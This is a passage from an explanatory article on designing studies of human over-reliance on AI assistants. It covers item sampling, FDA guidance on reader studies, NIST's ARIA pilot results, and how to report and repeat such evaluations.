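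The mistake can make a study report effects that don't exist. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with no real difference to see how often two common tests would report one. One test treated only the people as a sample, and the other treated only the items. In extreme cases, both gave false alarms at least ten times as often as they should. The usual remedy today is a mixed model, which estimates how much results vary between people and between items and includes both kinds of variation in the margin of error. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* describes such models for a range of designs.

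Wells and Windschitl stress in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* that the sample of items can also affect what an experiment measures. Comparing a single confident wrong answer with a single hesitant one is like comparing one male actor with one female actor, because the two may also differ in other ways.

Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, disagrees that items should be representative and argues that psychologists have thought about stimulus selection wrongly for at least 60 years. He and his colleagues want researchers to choose stimuli that rule out other explanations for a result, not stimuli that resemble the ones they left out. This makes sense for an experiment on whether confident wording misleads people, because nobody has a list of all confident sentences to sample from. The benefits agency does have a list, and its claim is about the items on it,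 so a representative sample still suits its evaluation.

*Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, the article behind Simonsohn's post, recommends that researchers divide the possible items into kinds, sample from each kind by a procedure others can repeat, and plot the results for each item. These practices suit either purpose. If caseworkers accept three of the 50 wrong answers 90% of the time, the agency should know which three. With eight people per answer, though, each item's rate is a very rough estimate, and some rates will look extreme by chance.

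Hullman and colleagues also advise researchers to simulate a study before running it. The agency could invent data for 400 caseworkers under several plausible acceptance rates, analyse them as planned, and see how often the analysis recovers the rate used to generate the data. It could also compare the accuracy of always following the AI with the best accuracy anyone could achieve. When the AI is 95% accurate, these are at most 5 points apart, so overall accuracy will be a poor measure of how well someone catches errors.

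### What the FDA asks of medical software

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA accepts three kinds of experiment to support the sale of a product. A field test studies the software in ordinary clinical work. An enriched reader study uses old cases, with more disease than normal, to replace a field test that would need too many patients. A stress test uses old cases that are harder than usual but still of a kind the software is meant for. For software that finds polyps of all sizes in the colon, for example, researchers might include more small ones than usual.

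It encourages stress tests because they need fewer cases and provide information about important groups of patients. But it warns that they can exaggerate the benefit, for example if the software helps most with difficult cases. It also advises makers to calculate margins of error that reflect differences between readers, differences between cases and, where relevant, uncertainty about the right answers.

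The guidance seems to contradict the procedure for the benefits agency on one point. The FDA recommends against enriching a set according to the software's own performance, whereas the agency's researchers draw half of the wrong answers but only about a tenth of the right ones. The guidance doesn't explain the rule, but a maker who could pick cases by how well its software did on them could obtain almost any result. The agency's researchers avoid this by drawing at random within each group, with known probabilities, and by weighting the results. A typical reader study reports the shares of diseased and healthy patients that readers classify correctly, and overrepresenting the software's errors without weighting would distort both figures. A company that wants approval should follow the FDA's rule.

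FDA also prefers, but does not require, a fully crossed study, in which every reader sees every case. This design gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases, which is useful in medical research, where confirming each case may require a biopsy. It is less suitable for a study of over-reliance, because a participant would have to judge 1,000 answers to see all 50 errors at a realistic rate.

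The recommendations aren't binding. They apply to software that points out possible abnormalities, not to software that makes a diagnosis or sorts patients by urgency. The first version dates from 2012, and in July 2026 the FDA website still listed the 2022 version as final.

### NIST's three kinds of test

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried combining three kinds of chatbot test in its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). NIST describes model testing as confirming what an application can do, red teaming as trying to make it fail, and field testing as seeing what happens under regular use. In the pilot, which Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, five organisations submitted seven applications. The tasks were to plan a meal, to plan a trip, and to discuss a television series without giving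 away the plot.

The kinds of test differ mainly in how they produce items. For model testing, NIST wrote the requests in advance. Red teamers were instructed to break the application's rules, for example by getting it to recommend a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu. Field testers chose their own questions within a task and stopped when they had the information they needed. People then marked the 508 resulting conversations for problems, and the human testers filled in questionnaires.

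NIST (2025) gives example scores from 0 to 10 for three applications, where higher means riskier. The applications did different tasks, so only the scores within a row are comparable.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

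Red teaming produced the worst score for only one of the three applications. The meal planner did worst on NIST's own requests. All eight were about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including one that asked for them "the more raw, the better". The 6.30 might reflect those eight requests more than the application.

In all three examples, the overall score equals the highest of the three separate scores. This is a reasonable way to make sure nobody overlooks a problem, but it doesn't estimate how risky the application is in use. The field-testing score comes closest to such an estimate, but NIST set the tasks, so the conversations aren't a random sample of real requests.

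The pilot didn't measure over-reliance either. Field testers reported on a questionnaire whether they could rely on the application and how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip, but not whether they had accepted particular wrong answers. Researchers could measure over-reliance by grading the answers in the field conversations and asking testers afterwards what they believed or planned to do.

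The pilot also shows how much results can depend on grading. In the first round of marking, people who gave a yes or no answer found a broken rule 29% of the time, compared with 18% in the results NIST labels as calibrated. The two sets may not cover the same conversations, but a gap this large is a good reason to report how graders reached agreement.

NIST is still developing ARIA's methods. Its overview, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, says the programme is not for oversight or certification. In the pilot report, NIST planned to work on weighting its indicators and measuring uncertainty. On September 18, 2026, it published a planning manual for organisations that want to run ARIA-style evaluations. A month earlier, it had released a draft of a more general method, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which organisations can use to assemble tests around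 their own goals. Comments on the draft closed on October 6.

### When to add a stress set

The benefits agency needs a separate stress set, like the hospital's set of dangerous doses, if an error could do serious harm but is too rare to appear in the graded sample. Finding no errors of a given kind among 2,000 answers shows only that the rate is probably below 3 in 2,000. At 40,000 questions a month, there could still be up to 60 such errors.

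The evaluation should also use a stress set for conditions that past requests can't represent. For example, logs from May won't include requests affected by a new law that takes effect in January, or letters that mislead the assistant if claimants learn to write them only later.

The researchers can hide these items among ordinary ones, replacing each person's single natural error with a planted one so that participants still see one wrong answer in 20. They should recruit people who were not in the main study and tell them afterwards which answer was wrong, particularly if participants might otherwise use it at work. They should also keep the two results separate, because an average would describe neither kind of error. For example, acceptance rates of 30% on natural errors and 60% on planted ones average to 45%.

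### What to report

Readers can judge what a reliance study shows about real use only if they know how its items were selected. The next table lists the information they need, with invented entries for the benefits agency.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| The claim, fixed in advance | Effect of the assistant on the share of questions about the rules that caseworkers answer correctly |
| Population and dates | Questions typed into the assistant in May; questions to colleagues not covered |
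| Exclusions | 2,140 messages drawn, 140 dropped because they contained no question |
| AI version and settings | The version in use in May, with the answers it gave then |
| Grading | Two specialists, who disagreed on 6% of answers before discussion |
| AI accuracy | 95% in the graded sample and 95% in each participant's set |
| Selection chances | 1 in 2 for wrong answers, 1 in 9.5 for right ones |
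| Number of items | 50 wrong and 200 right; 20 per person, one of them wrong |
| Participants | 400 caseworkers with the assistant and 80 without; their experience compared with that of all 3,000 |
| What participants knew | The assistant's accuracy, but not that each set had exactly one error |
| Incentives | Normal working time, with a bonus for each right answer |
| Definition of each rate | Over-reliance out of all trials with a wrong answer, and out of those where the caseworker would have been right alone |
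| Margins of error | Calculated from variation between people and between items |
| Results by item | Acceptance of each of the 50 wrong answers |
| Stress set | How the researchers made it, and its results on their own |

In this design, the researchers would have to estimate the second over-reliance rate using the group without the assistant, because caseworkers with the assistant give no first answer.

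### After an update

The agency can reuse the same items with new participants if it changes only how the assistant displays its answers, but it needs new items if it changes the model. The FDA draws the same distinction and encourages makers to collect new, independent cases after retraining. Otherwise developers can fit the software to the test, even by accident. If they see the 100 wrong answers and fix them all, the assistant will score perfectly on the old items even if it still makes errors on others.

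If makers still want to reuse cases, FDA recommends drawing them at random from a growing collection, limiting how often any case appears, and letting developers see only summary results. Makers should also report results separately for old and new cases. Much better results on the old cases would suggest that the software has been tuned to them.

The agency doesn't have to repeat the whole experiment after every update. It can start by drawing new questions and grading the new model's answers, which requires no participants. Suppose the original model made 100 errors. Sixty were outdated amounts, which caseworkers accepted 20% of the time, and 40 were overlooked exceptions to a rule, which they accepted 50% of the time, so they accepted 32 errors in all. In 2,000 answers, the new model makes ten errors of the first kind and 40 of the second. If caseworkers respond to each kind as before,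 they will accept 22 of these 50 errors. The over-reliance rate would rise from 32% to 44%, although the number of wrong answers accepted would fall from 32 to 22.

This prediction depends on the assumption that people will respond as before. The agency should test caseworkers again if the new model makes new kinds of error, explains its answers differently or sounds more certain, or if caseworkers start using the assistant for new kinds of question. Even without these changes, a second test after a few months of use would show whether caseworkers have begun to check the assistant's answers less.

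Between experiments, the agency could grade 200 random answers a month. It would then usually notice if the error rate doubled from 5% to 10%, but not if the errors became more convincing.
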